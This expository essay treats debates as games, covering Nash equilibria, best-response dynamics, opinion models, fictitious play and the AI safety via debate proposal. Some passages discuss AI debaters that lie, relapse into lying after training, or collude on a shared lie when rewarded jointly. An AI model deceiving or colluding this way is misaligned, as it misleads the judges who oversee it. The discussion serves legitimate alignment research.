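# Equilibria of debates in which both sides keep revising their positions

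## Two debaters, their positions and what counts as an equilibrium

Two people who disagree can respond to each other by changing their positions. One might drop a weak claim, move to a stronger one, or adopt the other's position. If both keep doing this, they may reach a point where neither has a reason to change again. Game theorists, who study choices whose payoff depends on what other people choose, call such a point a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, who defined it in 1950. The idea applies to arguments between people, and researchers have recently also used it to design debates between AI systems.

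In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge, who names the winner. In their example, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Either of them could have given a different answer at the start, and Alice may well wish she had after hearing Bob's.

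A debater's *position* is the answer they currently defend, though in other debates it may be a degree of belief or a whole set of claims. *Refinement* means replacing one's position with another after seeing the opponent's position or arguments. Whether a refinement is worth making depends on the payoffs. To extend the original example slightly, suppose there are only three places to choose from, and the judge, after hearing all the arguments, prefers Hawaii to Bali and Bali to Alaska. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 if they name the same place. Alice's payoffs are as follows, and Bob's are the negatives of hers.

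| | Bob: Alaska | Bob: Bali | Bob: Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: Alaska | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Alice: Bali | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Alice: Hawaii | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A *best response* is a position that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's position. Alice has two best responses to Alaska, Bali and Hawaii, but only Hawaii is a best response to Bali. If the two take turns revising, starting from the original disagreement, Alice moves from Alaska to Hawaii. Bob is then losing with Bali, so he moves to Hawaii as well. Neither moves again, because whoever leaves Hawaii while the other stays loses. Repeatedly moving to a best response is called *best-response dynamics*. A pair of positions from which neither debater gains by changing alone is a *Nash equilibrium*, and in this table Hawaii against Hawaii is the only one.

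The debaters agree at equilibrium in this table, but the definition doesn't require agreement. With other payoffs, two debaters can be at equilibrium while still disagreeing, as long as neither would do better by changing position.

### Where the revising happens

Alice can change her mind in the middle of a debate. She can also argue for Alaska, lose, and argue for Hawaii the next time she and Bob debate the same question. If Alice is an AI system, a training algorithm can adjust her after many thousands of debates so that she opens with Hawaii, even if she never switched answers during any of them. These processes are different, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

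Irving and colleagues did not allow debaters to switch answers during a debate. If Alice replied to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", they wrote, Bob should win, since Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. This rule looks harsh, and they conceded that it is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk. They adopted it because a short debate is supposed to stand in for a long one. A complete case for the best holiday would cover many topics, such as beaches, February temperatures and passports, with objections to every point and replies to every objection. One debate follows a single path through that tree. The path is informative only if each side has chosen it as its strongest line and is held to the result, which a debater could avoid by jumping to another branch whenever she was losing. So in this protocol debaters refine their answers through training, not within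 a debate, and Alice can learn that Hawaii is the better answer only after losing with Alaska.

The same paper reports a small experiment that bears on the rule. An honest program and a lying one argued over which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge, a neural network, saw only the four or six pixels they chose to reveal. With six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it did not. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Part of the gap arises because a liar that had not committed to a digit won whenever the judge guessed wrong. But the liar also clearly gained a lot from being able to fit its lie to the pixels already revealed.

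Later experiments have mostly kept the ban, sometimes in a stricter form. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a language model picks a stance, and its instructions forbid it to concede or abandon that stance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to defend a true statement and another copy to defend a false one. They also required each copy to keep to a single line of reasoning, because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position and leave the judge with nothing to choose between.

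In the 2018 proposal, the debaters pick their own answers and may both pick the same one, so neither has to lie. When sides are assigned, a debater can revise its arguments but not its answer. Experiments with assigned sides therefore measure how well a judge tells a true statement from a false one, but they provide little evidence about which answers two debaters would settle on if they were free to change them.

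When two debaters argue the same question repeatedly, they could use what they remember from earlier rounds. Irving and colleagues argued that memory doesn't change optimal play when one side's gain is always the other's loss, because a debater does at least as well by treating each debate as a separate game. This no longer holds if both sides can gain. Memory then matters because Alice may give way on the holiday this year in return for Bob giving way next year.

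Training revises each debater's whole *strategy*, its rule for what to answer and how to reply in any situation. Irving and colleagues hoped that these revisions would settle down, but acknowledged that they might not. Both systems could learn to be honest and, because neither lies any more, forget how to expose a lie. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

### Contests and shared payoffs

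Everything so far has assumed a judge who names one winner. This makes the debate *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the first player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts the claim under debate, and the second player's is one minus that probability. These payoffs add up to one rather than zero, but the difference doesn't affect strategy. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, also set one debater's payoff to the negative of the other's, and they treat the choice of answers as a separate game that comes before the arguing.

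Many discussions are not like this. Suppose that Alice and Bob are a couple choosing between Alaska and Bali for a holiday together. One of the small games in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) fits them well: each gets 1 if their choices match and loses 10 if they don't. Both choosing Alaska is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Bali. In a third equilibrium, each of them tosses a fair coin. Each then gets −4.5 on average, but neither can improve on this alone, because both choices do equally badly against a coin-tosser. An equilibrium in which at least one side chooses at random with fixed probabilities is a *mixed equilibrium*.

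Those payoffs don't depend on which place makes the better holiday, so the couple can match on the worse destination as securely as on the better one. Payoffs that also reward accuracy would help, though perhaps less than one might hope. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) models debaters who may care about the truth and who sometimes make errors. It looks for pairs of strategies that are best responses to each other, including pairs in which one debater cooperates more than the other. To choose one equilibrium as its prediction, the paper introduces an imaginary "epistemic planner" who steers the debaters to whichever equilibrium serves the truth best. This is a reasonable way to find out what debate could achieve at its best, but real debaters have no planner and may reach a worse outcome.

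Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both AI debaters for honest behaviour, but chose a contest instead. Nobody can write down in advance what honesty looks like, so in practice the reward would go to statements that sound consistent, and two debaters could earn it by agreeing on a lie. Bob has a reason to expose Alice's lie in a contest, but he may have none if they share the reward.

### What Nash's theorem guarantees

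The first table had an equilibrium in which neither debater randomised, but not every table does. Suppose the judge's preferences form a cycle: Bali beats Alaska because it is warmer, Hawaii beats Bali because an American needs no passport, and Alaska beats Hawaii because it is cheaper. Then, whatever positions the two debaters hold, at least one of them would do better by switching. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each debater naming each place a third of the time.

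In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) says that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many positions, has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise.

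The 1951 version of the proof is worth following, because at its centre is a rule for revising positions. Take a debater who currently defends position *a* with probability p(a). For each position, let g(a) be the amount by which it would pay more than the debater's present mixture, or zero if it would not pay more. The revised probability is

new p(a) = (p(a) + g(a)) / (1 + the sum of all the g's).

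In the ring, when Alice argues for Alaska and Bob argues for Bali, Alice's payoff is −1. She would gain 1 by switching to Bali and 2 by switching to Hawaii, so her new probabilities are 1/4 for Alaska, 1/4 for Bali and 1/2 for Hawaii. Bob is winning and can't gain by switching, so he stays with Bali.

At an equilibrium all the g's are zero, so the rule changes nothing. Conversely, if the rule changes nothing, all the g's are zero and the combination is an equilibrium. This is because any mixture contains at least one position whose payoff is no higher than the mixture's average, so its g is zero. If any other g were positive, the division would shrink this position's probability, and the rule would change the mixture. The equilibria are therefore exactly the combinations that the rule leaves unchanged. Since the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one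 such combination exists.

The theorem guarantees only that a resting point exists, not that applying the rule repeatedly will lead to it. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, point out that the revising process in Nash's proof does not in general converge to an equilibrium. They also give a game in which no deterministic process of a very broad class converges to an equilibrium from every starting point. Their game is a special one, and the result does not apply to processes that involve chance.

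The theorem as stated covers only finite sets of positions, but a debater whose position is a probability between 0 and 1 has infinitely many to choose from. An equilibrium still exists if the range of positions is closed and bounded and the payoffs have no jumps. A judge who gives the whole prize to whoever comes closer to some number creates a jump, because a tiny change of position can turn a loss into a win.

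### Four questions about any such debate

There are four separate questions about equilibrium in a debate: whether one exists, whether there is only one, whether the debaters reach it by revising their positions, and whether the answer they defend there is true. It is easy to treat an answer to one question as an answer to the next, usually by calling a debate "settled".

A debate that has an equilibrium may have more than one. The couple who must travel together, for example, have one equilibrium in Alaska and another in Bali. In a zero-sum debate all equilibria have the same payoffs, as Nash noted in 1950, but they can still contain different answers. Even when there is only one equilibrium, the debaters may never reach it. The ring has exactly one, yet debaters who keep moving to a best response go round the ring forever. Debaters who do settle on an answer may still be wrong, because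 a judge sets the payoffs. If they settle on Hawaii, they have found out what the judge prefers, which may or may not be the best destination.

For the last question, theorists have tried to design debates in which the judge's verdict is correct. Kovařík and Carey call a debate *truth-promoting* if every one of its equilibria yields the correct answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with the stronger guarantee that honesty is a *dominant strategy* on every question, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that for each dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that beats it. Bob's strategy might be hard to find, since it can depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

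How much any of this helps in practice depends a good deal on who is judging. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people without expertise in the subject picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Even after the debate, they still sided with the false statement in more than two cases out of five.

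## When repeated best responses converge, and when they cycle

Whether two debaters who keep revising ever come to rest depends on how each one's best response shifts when the other moves. A discussion without a judge makes the simplest case. Alice and Bob disagree about the chance that a passport will arrive before the holiday. Each has private evidence that points to some number s between 0 and 1. Each wants to stay close to that evidence but also dislikes being far from the other, perhaps because disagreement is unpleasant or because the other's judgement deserves some respect. Let x be a debater's own position, y the opponent's, and w the weight on the opponent, a number between 0 and 1. The debater chooses x to minimise the cost

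(1 − w)(x − s)² + w(x − y)².

The slope of this loss is zero at x = (1 − w)s + wy, so the best response is a weighted average of one's own evidence, s, and the opponent's position, y.

Suppose Alice's evidence points to 0 and Bob's to 1, both use w = 1/2, and each opens at the position their evidence suggests. Alice moves first, to 0.5. Bob replies with 0.75, Alice goes back to 0.375, and Bob comes down to 0.6875. Alice overshoots at first because Bob is still at 1 when she moves. As they continue, Alice approaches 1/3 and Bob approaches 2/3. At those positions, each is halfway between their own evidence and the other's position, so neither has a reason to move.

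No other pair of positions has this property. Suppose there were two equilibria, and let d be the difference between Alice's positions in them and e the difference between Bob's. Alice's evidence is the same in both, so the best-response formula gives d = we. For Bob it gives e = wd. Together these give d = w²d, so d must be zero when w is below 1, and then e is zero too.

The same subtraction shows how fast the positions converge. After Alice moves, her distance from her equilibrium position is w times Bob's distance from his, and after Bob replies, his distance is w times hers. A full round therefore multiplies each distance by w². With w = 1/2, Alice's distances from 1/3 are 1/6, 1/24 and 1/96. Shrinking the distance to a hundredth of its original size takes 22 rounds with w = 0.9 and 230 with w = 0.99. If both move at once, each step multiplies the larger of the two distances by at most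 w.

A contraction is a rule that always brings points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such a rule has exactly one fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly converges to it from any start. Brouwer's theorem, which Nash used, guarantees only that a fixed point exists. *Competition, Switching, and Control in Coupled Adoption-Opinion Dynamics* (2026) uses the contraction argument to prove that a larger model, in which a network of people form opinions and also decide what to adopt, has a single equilibrium.

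The opening positions don't matter here as long as the evidence stays the same. If Alice opened at 0.9 as a bluff, she would still end up at 1/3.

### Converging without agreeing

Alice and Bob stop revising while they still disagree. The gap between their final positions is (1 − w)/(1 + w) times the gap between their evidence, or one third of it when w = 1/2 and one nineteenth when w = 0.9. The fact that they stopped revising therefore doesn't show that either persuaded the other.

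Alice and Bob would also both do better if they moved closer together. At the equilibrium of 1/3 and 2/3, each has a loss of 1/9, while at 0.4 and 0.6 each would have a loss of 1/10. But Alice won't stay at 0.4, because once Bob is at 0.6 she does better at 0.3. The equilibrium isn't especially accurate either. If the two pieces of evidence are equally reliable, the sensible estimate is 1/2, and neither debater reaches it.

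The weights can matter more than the evidence. If Alice cares only about being close to Bob, while Bob puts some weight on his evidence, they end up agreeing on the position Bob's evidence points to, however poor that evidence is. If neither gives any weight to evidence (w = 1 for both), every shared position is an equilibrium, and where they end up depends on where they began and who moves.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

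Sociologists used this model before anyone interpreted it as a game. In an earlier model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, people in a network repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours'. Under fairly general conditions they all end up with the same opinion, which seldom happens in real groups. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen therefore gave each person a fixed internal opinion that is included in every average. Each person then expresses a compromise between this internal opinion and what their neighbours express.

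Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012) pointed out in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* that taking this average is the same as minimising a sum of squared distances like the one above. People who average without thinking about strategy are therefore following best-response dynamics, and Bindel and colleagues showed that they converge to the game's only Nash equilibrium. Alice and Bob with w = 1/2 are the case of two neighbours who give each other the same weight as their own internal opinions.

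Treating the debate as a game also lets us measure the effect of the remaining disagreement. When influence runs both ways with equal weight, Bindel and colleagues proved that the total penalty for disagreement at equilibrium is at most 9/8 of the lowest possible total. For Alice and Bob, the ratio is 10/9. When influence can run one way, the ratio has no upper limit. For example, if a large crowd listens to one celebrity who listens to nobody, everyone in the crowd moves away from their own opinion, and the celebrity has no reason to move toward them.

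Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, studied the same game, using a number K for each person's stubbornness, which equals (1 − w)/w when there are two people. They found that if some people are stubborn, each person ends at a weighted average of the stubborn people's initial opinions. In their version, the initial opinion is also the one a person is stubborn about, so changing it changes the outcome. This doesn't contradict the claim that Alice's bluff makes no difference, because a bluff changes her opening position but not her evidence.

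The guarantee weakens if people also choose whom to listen to. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) describes a game in which each person listens only to those whose expressed opinions are closest to that person's internal opinion. Such a game may have no equilibrium unless people randomise, because a small change of opinion can change who listens to whom.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, used language models to test whether the Friedkin-Johnsen model describes debaters who exchange arguments rather than numbers. Three copies of a language model each ranked possible diseases for a list of symptoms, with probabilities. In each of five further rounds, each copy saw one other copy's answer and explanation and revised its own. They ran this 30 times with each of three language models. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, no position can leave the range of the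 opening positions, just as Alice and Bob never leave the range from 0 to 1. But the probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above every copy's opening estimate in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

Pokharel and Dantu explain this by a hidden belief that pulls on each copy and may differ from its opening answer. In runs left out of the fitting, this version accounted for 44% of the variation in Llama's changes, against 4% for Friedkin-Johnsen. For gpt-oss-20b, the hidden belief made predictions much worse and the older models did better, but Friedkin-Johnsen still accounted for only 12% of the variation. Friedkin-Johnsen is therefore a poor guide to what these systems do from one round to the next. The hidden-belief version also settles if the steps aren't too large, because it still combines a pull towards a fixed point with a pull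 towards the neighbour. Llama moved the most but was the least accurate, settling on the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the others.

### A judge whose preferences run in a circle

The next example again uses a judge who names a winner. This judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Cyprus to Bali, and Alaska to Cyprus, which is the ring from the previous section with Cyprus replacing Hawaii. Alice's payoffs are shown below, and Bob's are their negatives.

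| | Bob: Alaska | Bob: Bali | Bob: Cyprus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: Alaska | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Alice: Bali | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Alice: Cyprus | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Alice starts with Alaska and Bob with Bali. Alice is losing, so she moves to Cyprus. Bob then moves to Alaska, Alice to Bali, Bob to Cyprus, Alice to Alaska and Bob to Bali. After six moves they are back where they started. Every move turned a loss into a win for whoever made it, so if the judge stops the debate, whoever moved last wins.

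Naming each place a third of the time is the only equilibrium. Suppose that Bob names Alaska, Bali and Cyprus with probabilities p, q and r. Alice's expected payoffs from the three places are then r − q, p − r and q − p, which add up to zero. The game is symmetric, so neither debater can expect more than zero at equilibrium, and none of the three payoffs can be positive. Since they add up to zero, all three must be zero, so p, q and r are equal. The same argument applies to Alice's probabilities.

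A panel of judges can have cyclic preferences like this judge's even when each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks Cyprus first, then Bali, then Alaska. A second ranks Bali first, then Alaska, then Cyprus, and a third ranks Alaska first, then Cyprus, then Bali. Two of the three judges prefer Cyprus to Bali, two prefer Bali to Alaska, and two prefer Alaska to Cyprus. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem with voting in the eighteenth century. Training can also produce a cycle, and the relapse into lying that Irving and colleagues feared would be one.

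The order of play also matters. If Alice has to name her place first and Bob hears it before he answers, there is an equilibrium without randomising, in which Bob always names the place that beats hers. It is stable, but we learn nothing about holidays from it, because Alice loses whatever she names. Milchtaich, an economist who studies games of this kind, notes that when players take turns and see every earlier move, some sequence of best replies leads from any starting strategies to an equilibrium without randomising. Other sequences can still cycle, so debaters who improve their plans in an unlucky order may never reach one.

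### When every improvement climbs the same hill

What separates the passport discussion from the ring is whether the two debaters' improvements add up to anything. In the passport discussion they do. Let x and y now be Alice's and Bob's positions and a and b their evidence, and take

F = (1 − w)(x − a)² + (1 − w)(y − b)² + w(x − y)².

If Alice moves while Bob stays put, the middle term doesn't change and the other two make up her cost, so F falls by as much as her cost does. Likewise, when Bob moves, F falls by as much as his cost does. In the example above, F starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.172, toward its minimum of 1/6.

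Game theorists call a function that tracks every player's gains in this way a potential. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied the games that have one. By convention a potential rises when a player gains, so here it is −F. If there are finitely many positions, the debate must converge. Each improvement raises the potential, so the debaters can never return to a pair of positions they have left. They must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a pair where neither can improve alone. The ring has no potential, because a potential would have to rise six times in a row and end at its starting value.

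A judged contest can also have this property. Suppose a single judge ranks the answers consistently, as in the first table of the previous section. A debater can then improve their result against a given opponent only by switching to a higher-ranked answer. If the answers are numbered from lowest-ranked to highest, every improvement raises the sum of the two debaters' numbers. With a finite list of answers, that sum cannot rise forever, so the process must end, whether or not the judge's ranking is a good one.

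The convergence argument assumes that the debaters move one at a time. The couple who want to travel together share a single payoff, which serves as a potential. Suppose Alice has chosen Alaska and Bob has chosen Bali. If only Alice switches, they match and stop. If both switch at once, they swap places and can keep swapping forever, because each is responding to the other's previous choice.

A potential also doesn't guarantee that the process is quick. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) studies a version in which players shift their probabilities smoothly towards a best response. In well-behaved potential games, the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks exponentially, but the players may first stay at a mixed equilibrium for any length of time. For example, the couple may keep tossing coins for years before something tips them towards Alaska or Bali.

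### When one side's move encourages the other

Another condition that helps is *strategic complements*, which means that positions are ordered from low to high and that when one debater moves up, the other gains more (or loses less) by moving up too. In the passport discussion, a higher estimate becomes more attractive to Alice when Bob raises his. For smooth payoffs, the rate at which Alice's payoff rises with her own position must not fall as Bob's position rises. Here that rate increases by 2w for each unit Bob moves up, so the condition holds.

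Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that games with strategic complementarities have a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and that a very wide range of revising processes end up between the two. If the two coincide, every such process converges to that single equilibrium from any start.

Repeated best responses converge here because the sequences that start from the lowest and highest positions approach the same point. If Alice and Bob start at the lowest positions, (0, 0), and both reply at once with w = 1/2, they move to (0, 0.5), then (0.25, 0.5), then (0.25, 0.625). Their positions never fall, because a higher position on one side pushes the other side up. From the highest positions, (1, 1), they move to (0.5, 1), then (0.5, 0.75), then (0.375, 0.75), and never rise. Both sequences approach (1/3,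 2/3). Any other process that replies sensibly to recent positions is bounded by these two sequences and so converges to the same point, even if the debaters move in an irregular order or respond to positions that are slightly out of date. A contraction argument gives the speed of convergence more precisely, but this argument needs much less information about the payoffs.

The theorem is weak when the lowest and highest equilibria are far apart. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that these equilibria may be the two ends of the whole range, in which case the theorem rules out nothing. This is true of the couple's game if Alaska counts as low and Bali as high, so their endless swapping doesn't contradict the theorem. Stronger results need more assumptions. According to *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, Kandori and Rob proved in 1995 that every best-response path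 reaches an equilibrium if the game is finite and symmetric, the positions lie on a single scale, and the complementarity is strict. There may be several equilibria when the positions are discrete, as *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (2013) found for a version of the opinion game.

This condition is almost useless for contests, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If Bob's moving up makes moving up more attractive to Alice, then her moving up must make it less attractive to him. Both can satisfy the condition only if neither's benefit from moving depends on the other's position.

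### Replying to the opponent's whole record

For contests, a different remedy is to reply to everything the opponent has done so far. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, Alice and Bob debate the same question repeatedly. Before each debate, Alice counts how often Bob has given each answer, treats these proportions as his mixed strategy, and gives the best response to it. Bob does the same. Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that both players' proportions approach equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

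If both sides in the ring begin with Alaska and keep their current answer when another looks equally good, they then name Bali for three debates, Cyprus for six, Alaska for nine, Bali for twelve, and so on. After 136 debates, each side's record is 40% Alaska, 33% Cyprus and 26% Bali. After 1,396 debates, it is 36%, 33% and 31%. The proportions are approaching a third each, as Robinson's theorem implies.

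A simplified argument shows why. Let U be the most that Alice could earn per debate with one fixed answer against Bob's record. Let L be the lowest average to which Bob could hold Alice's record with one fixed answer. U is never below L, and they are equal only at equilibrium. Each new debate pulls Bob's record slightly towards his latest answer, and this pulls U towards whatever the latest pair of answers pays Alice. It pulls L towards the same payoff, because what Alice wins Bob loses. U and L are both moving towards the same number, so the gap between them shrinks. (This treats each debate as a tiny step. Full-sized steps overshoot, which is why the runs in the ring are so long.)

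Only the average of Alice's play comes close to equilibrium. She never starts to randomise. She names one place for longer and longer runs, and the 1,396 debates end with ninety Alaskas in a row. Anyone who had noticed could have beaten her ninety times by naming Bali. Berger therefore defines fictitious play's approach to equilibrium in terms of the players' beliefs about each other, which are these averages. With trained debaters, picking at random among all the past versions of Alice gives nearly equilibrium play, but keeping only the latest version gives a debater who always says Alaska.

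In games that aren't zero-sum, even the averages may not settle. Shapley showed this in 1964, and Milgrom and Roberts recall that his result discouraged further work on the method. A small change to the ring shows the problem. Suppose the debate is on a talk show that rewards disagreement, so both debaters get nothing if they name the same place. If they disagree, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. The encyclopedia article *Fictitious play* lists a game with these payoffs. If each debater got 1.5 for naming the same place, the payoffs would always add up to 3 and Robinson's theorem would apply.

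If Alice starts at Cyprus and Bob at Bali, they repeat one pair of answers for 3 debates, the next pair for 9, and the following ones for 24, 63, 162, 414 and 1,056. Each run is more than two and a half times as long as the one before, so by its end it makes up more than half of the history. After 262 debates, 86% of Alice's record is Alaska. After 1,732 debates, 85% of it is Cyprus. The only equilibrium is still a third for each answer, and Alice's record never gets near it. In the zero-sum ring the runs also grew, but only by three debates at a time, so each new run made up a smaller share of the total.

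### Debates with low regret

Robinson's theorem assumes that a debater can find the best response to a long record. In a real debate, the possible answers include every text of a given length, which is too many to check. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, studied what is still possible when debaters can't check every answer.

*Regret* measures how well an algorithm does. Alice's external regret after T debates is how much more she would have earned by giving the single best fixed answer every time. Her internal regret is the most she could have gained by replacing one particular answer with another every time she gave it. An algorithm has low regret if its regret per debate shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. If both sides of a zero-sum debate have low external regret, each side's average play approaches equilibrium. Alice has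 earned nearly as much as any fixed answer would have earned against Bob's record, and Bob has held her to nearly as little as any fixed answer of his would have against her record. The gap between U and L must therefore be small.

This is difficult because the number of possible answers, N, can be very large. If answers are a thousand bits long, N is 2 to the power of 1,000. Chen and colleagues suppose that each debater can consult an *oracle*, a device that returns the best response to a given history, as a rough stand-in for a capable language model. An earlier lower bound shows that no efficient algorithm relying on an exact oracle, as fictitious play does, can in general avoid regret of the order of √N, which here is a number with about 150 digits. But if the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before it picks the best response, an older algorithm keeps external regret over T debates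 to the order of √(T ln N). Here ln N is only about 693, so, ignoring constants, regret per debate falls to 0.1 after roughly 70,000 debates. Noise helps because an opponent can predict and exploit an exact best response.

Their own theorem extends this to both kinds of regret at once. Their algorithm keeps a list of possible changes to a debater's play, such as "give answer k whenever you would have given answer i". It uses a noisy oracle to find which changes would have helped most so far, then searches for a mixed strategy that those changes, taken together, would leave unchanged. Nash's proof also relies on a strategy that a revising rule leaves unchanged, but this algorithm can compute one quickly because only a few changes matter at any time. With high probability, internal and external regret both stay within order √(T ln N), and computing time per debate grows only polynomially with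 T.

Low internal regret matters mostly in debates that aren't zero-sum. If both sides have it, the record of their joint play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of answers at random from a known distribution and tells each debater only their own half. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither debater, having heard their half, would gain by giving a different answer. A Nash equilibrium also requires the two debaters' choices to be independent, so a correlated equilibrium is a weaker end point. For example, the couple can toss one coin that both can see, and go to Alaska on heads and Bali on tails. This is a correlated equilibrium in which they always match, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium because both choices depend on the same coin. If each tossed a separate coin, they would choose different places half the time. We may therefore know that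 two debaters have reached a correlated equilibrium and still know very little about which answer they will defend, since in this one both answers are equally likely.

Low external regret alone leads to something weaker still, a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which neither debater would gain by committing to one fixed answer before hearing from the mediator. The two fictitious players in the ring approach one. They always name the same place, so each gets zero, and no fixed answer averages more than zero against an even mix of all three places. But if Alice learned that the next answer was Alaska, she would gain by saying Bali. Chen and colleagues write that in zero-sum games all coarse correlated equilibria are Nash equilibria. This is true of each side's average play taken separately, but not of their joint play. In a Nash equilibrium they would choose independently and agree a third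 of the time, whereas these two debaters always agree.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding noise to real debates. Two copies of GPT-3.5 argued for assigned answers to 100 reading-comprehension questions, and a third copy judged the debates without having seen the text. The researchers added noise to the judge's probabilities shown to the debaters, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. Doing both raised the share of correct verdicts compared with no added noise (one-tailed p = 0.045). This is weak evidence because they tried three variants on a small sample. The experiment also concerned arguments within a single debate of at most five rounds, whereas the theorem concerns two debaters who meet thousands of times and choose their answers again each time.

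## Why one starting point can lead to several equilibria

Even if two debaters are certain to stop revising, their opening positions may not determine where they stop. Suppose Alice's evidence favours answer A and Bob's favours answer B. Each gets 1 for holding the answer their own evidence favours and 2 for agreeing with the other. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob: A | Bob: B |
|---|---|---|
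| Alice: A | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Alice: B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Alice starts with position A and Bob with position B, written (A, B), and each gets 1. If Alice revises first, she switches to B, which pays her 2. Returning to A would drop her back to 1, and leaving B would drop Bob from 3 to 0, so they stop at (B, B). If Bob revises first, he switches to A because that also pays him more, and they stop at (A, A). The evidence, payoffs and opening positions are the same in both cases, so the order of revision alone determines which equilibrium they reach.

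If both sides revise at the same time, they swap answers forever, as the travelling couple could. The first swap takes them to (B, A), where each defends the answer the other's evidence favours and neither gets anything.

There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let q be the probability that Bob holds B. Alice gets 1 + 2(1 − q) on average from A, because A always earns her 1 and Bob agrees with probability 1 − q. She gets 2q on average from B. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so 3 − 2q = 2q and q = 3/4. The game is the same for Bob with the answers swapped, so Alice holds A with probability 3/4. At this equilibrium they agree only 3/8 of the time and average 1.5 each, which is less than each would get if they agreed on either answer. They are also unlikely to stay there, because if Alice comes to think that q is even slightly above 3/4, she does better by always holding B.

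This game has a potential, which is 0 at (B, A), 2 at (A, B) and 3 at both agreements. Debaters who move one at a time must therefore stop, but they can stop at either agreement because both maximize the potential. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) report in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that, in potential games, the order of play is essentially irrelevant to whether best responses reach an equilibrium. The example shows that the order can still determine which equilibrium they reach.

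Whoever revises first gives up their own answer and gets a payoff of 2, while the other gets 3. A debater who looks ahead would therefore rather wait for the other to give way. If both wait, they remain at their original disagreement and get 1 each. If they do agree, their answer may reflect only which debater was more patient.

### When every shared position is an equilibrium

In the passport discussion, debaters with w = 1 care only about agreeing. Each one's best response is to adopt the other's position exactly, so every shared position is an equilibrium. If Alice opens at 0 and Bob at 1, the debate can end at very different shared positions.

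| How they revise | Where they end |
|---|---|
| In turn, going all the way, Alice first | both at 1 |
| In turn, going all the way, Bob first | both at 0 |
| In turn, closing half the gap each time, Alice first | both at 2/3 |
| In turn, closing half the gap each time, Bob first | both at 1/3 |
| At once, each closing half the gap | both at 1/2 |
| At once, Alice closing 10% of the gap and Bob 30% | both at 1/4 |
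| At once, both going all the way | they swap for ever |

Suppose Alice and Bob move simultaneously, with Alice closing a fraction a of the gap at each step and Bob a fraction b. Let x be Alice's position, which starts at 0, and y Bob's, which starts at 1. Her move raises bx by ab(y − x), and his lowers ay by the same amount, so bx + ay never changes. It equals a at the start and (a + b)z if they meet at a position z, so z = a/(a + b). They meet unless both close the whole gap at each step.

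If the debaters take equal steps at the same time, they meet at 1/2, which is right if their evidence is equally reliable. If Alice's evidence deserves three times the weight of Bob's, the sensible estimate is 1/4. To meet there, Bob would have to take steps three times as long as Alice's, but the debaters have no incentive to do this because they face no penalty at any shared position.

The continuum of equilibria disappears as soon as w is below 1. With w = 0.99 there is one equilibrium, with both debaters very close to 1/2. But they approach it so slowly that a real debate would probably end first. After ten rounds of best responses, both are at about 0.91 if Alice moved first and about 0.09 if Bob did, so the debate would seem to have two outcomes to anyone who watched only those rounds.

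### What makes the paths branch

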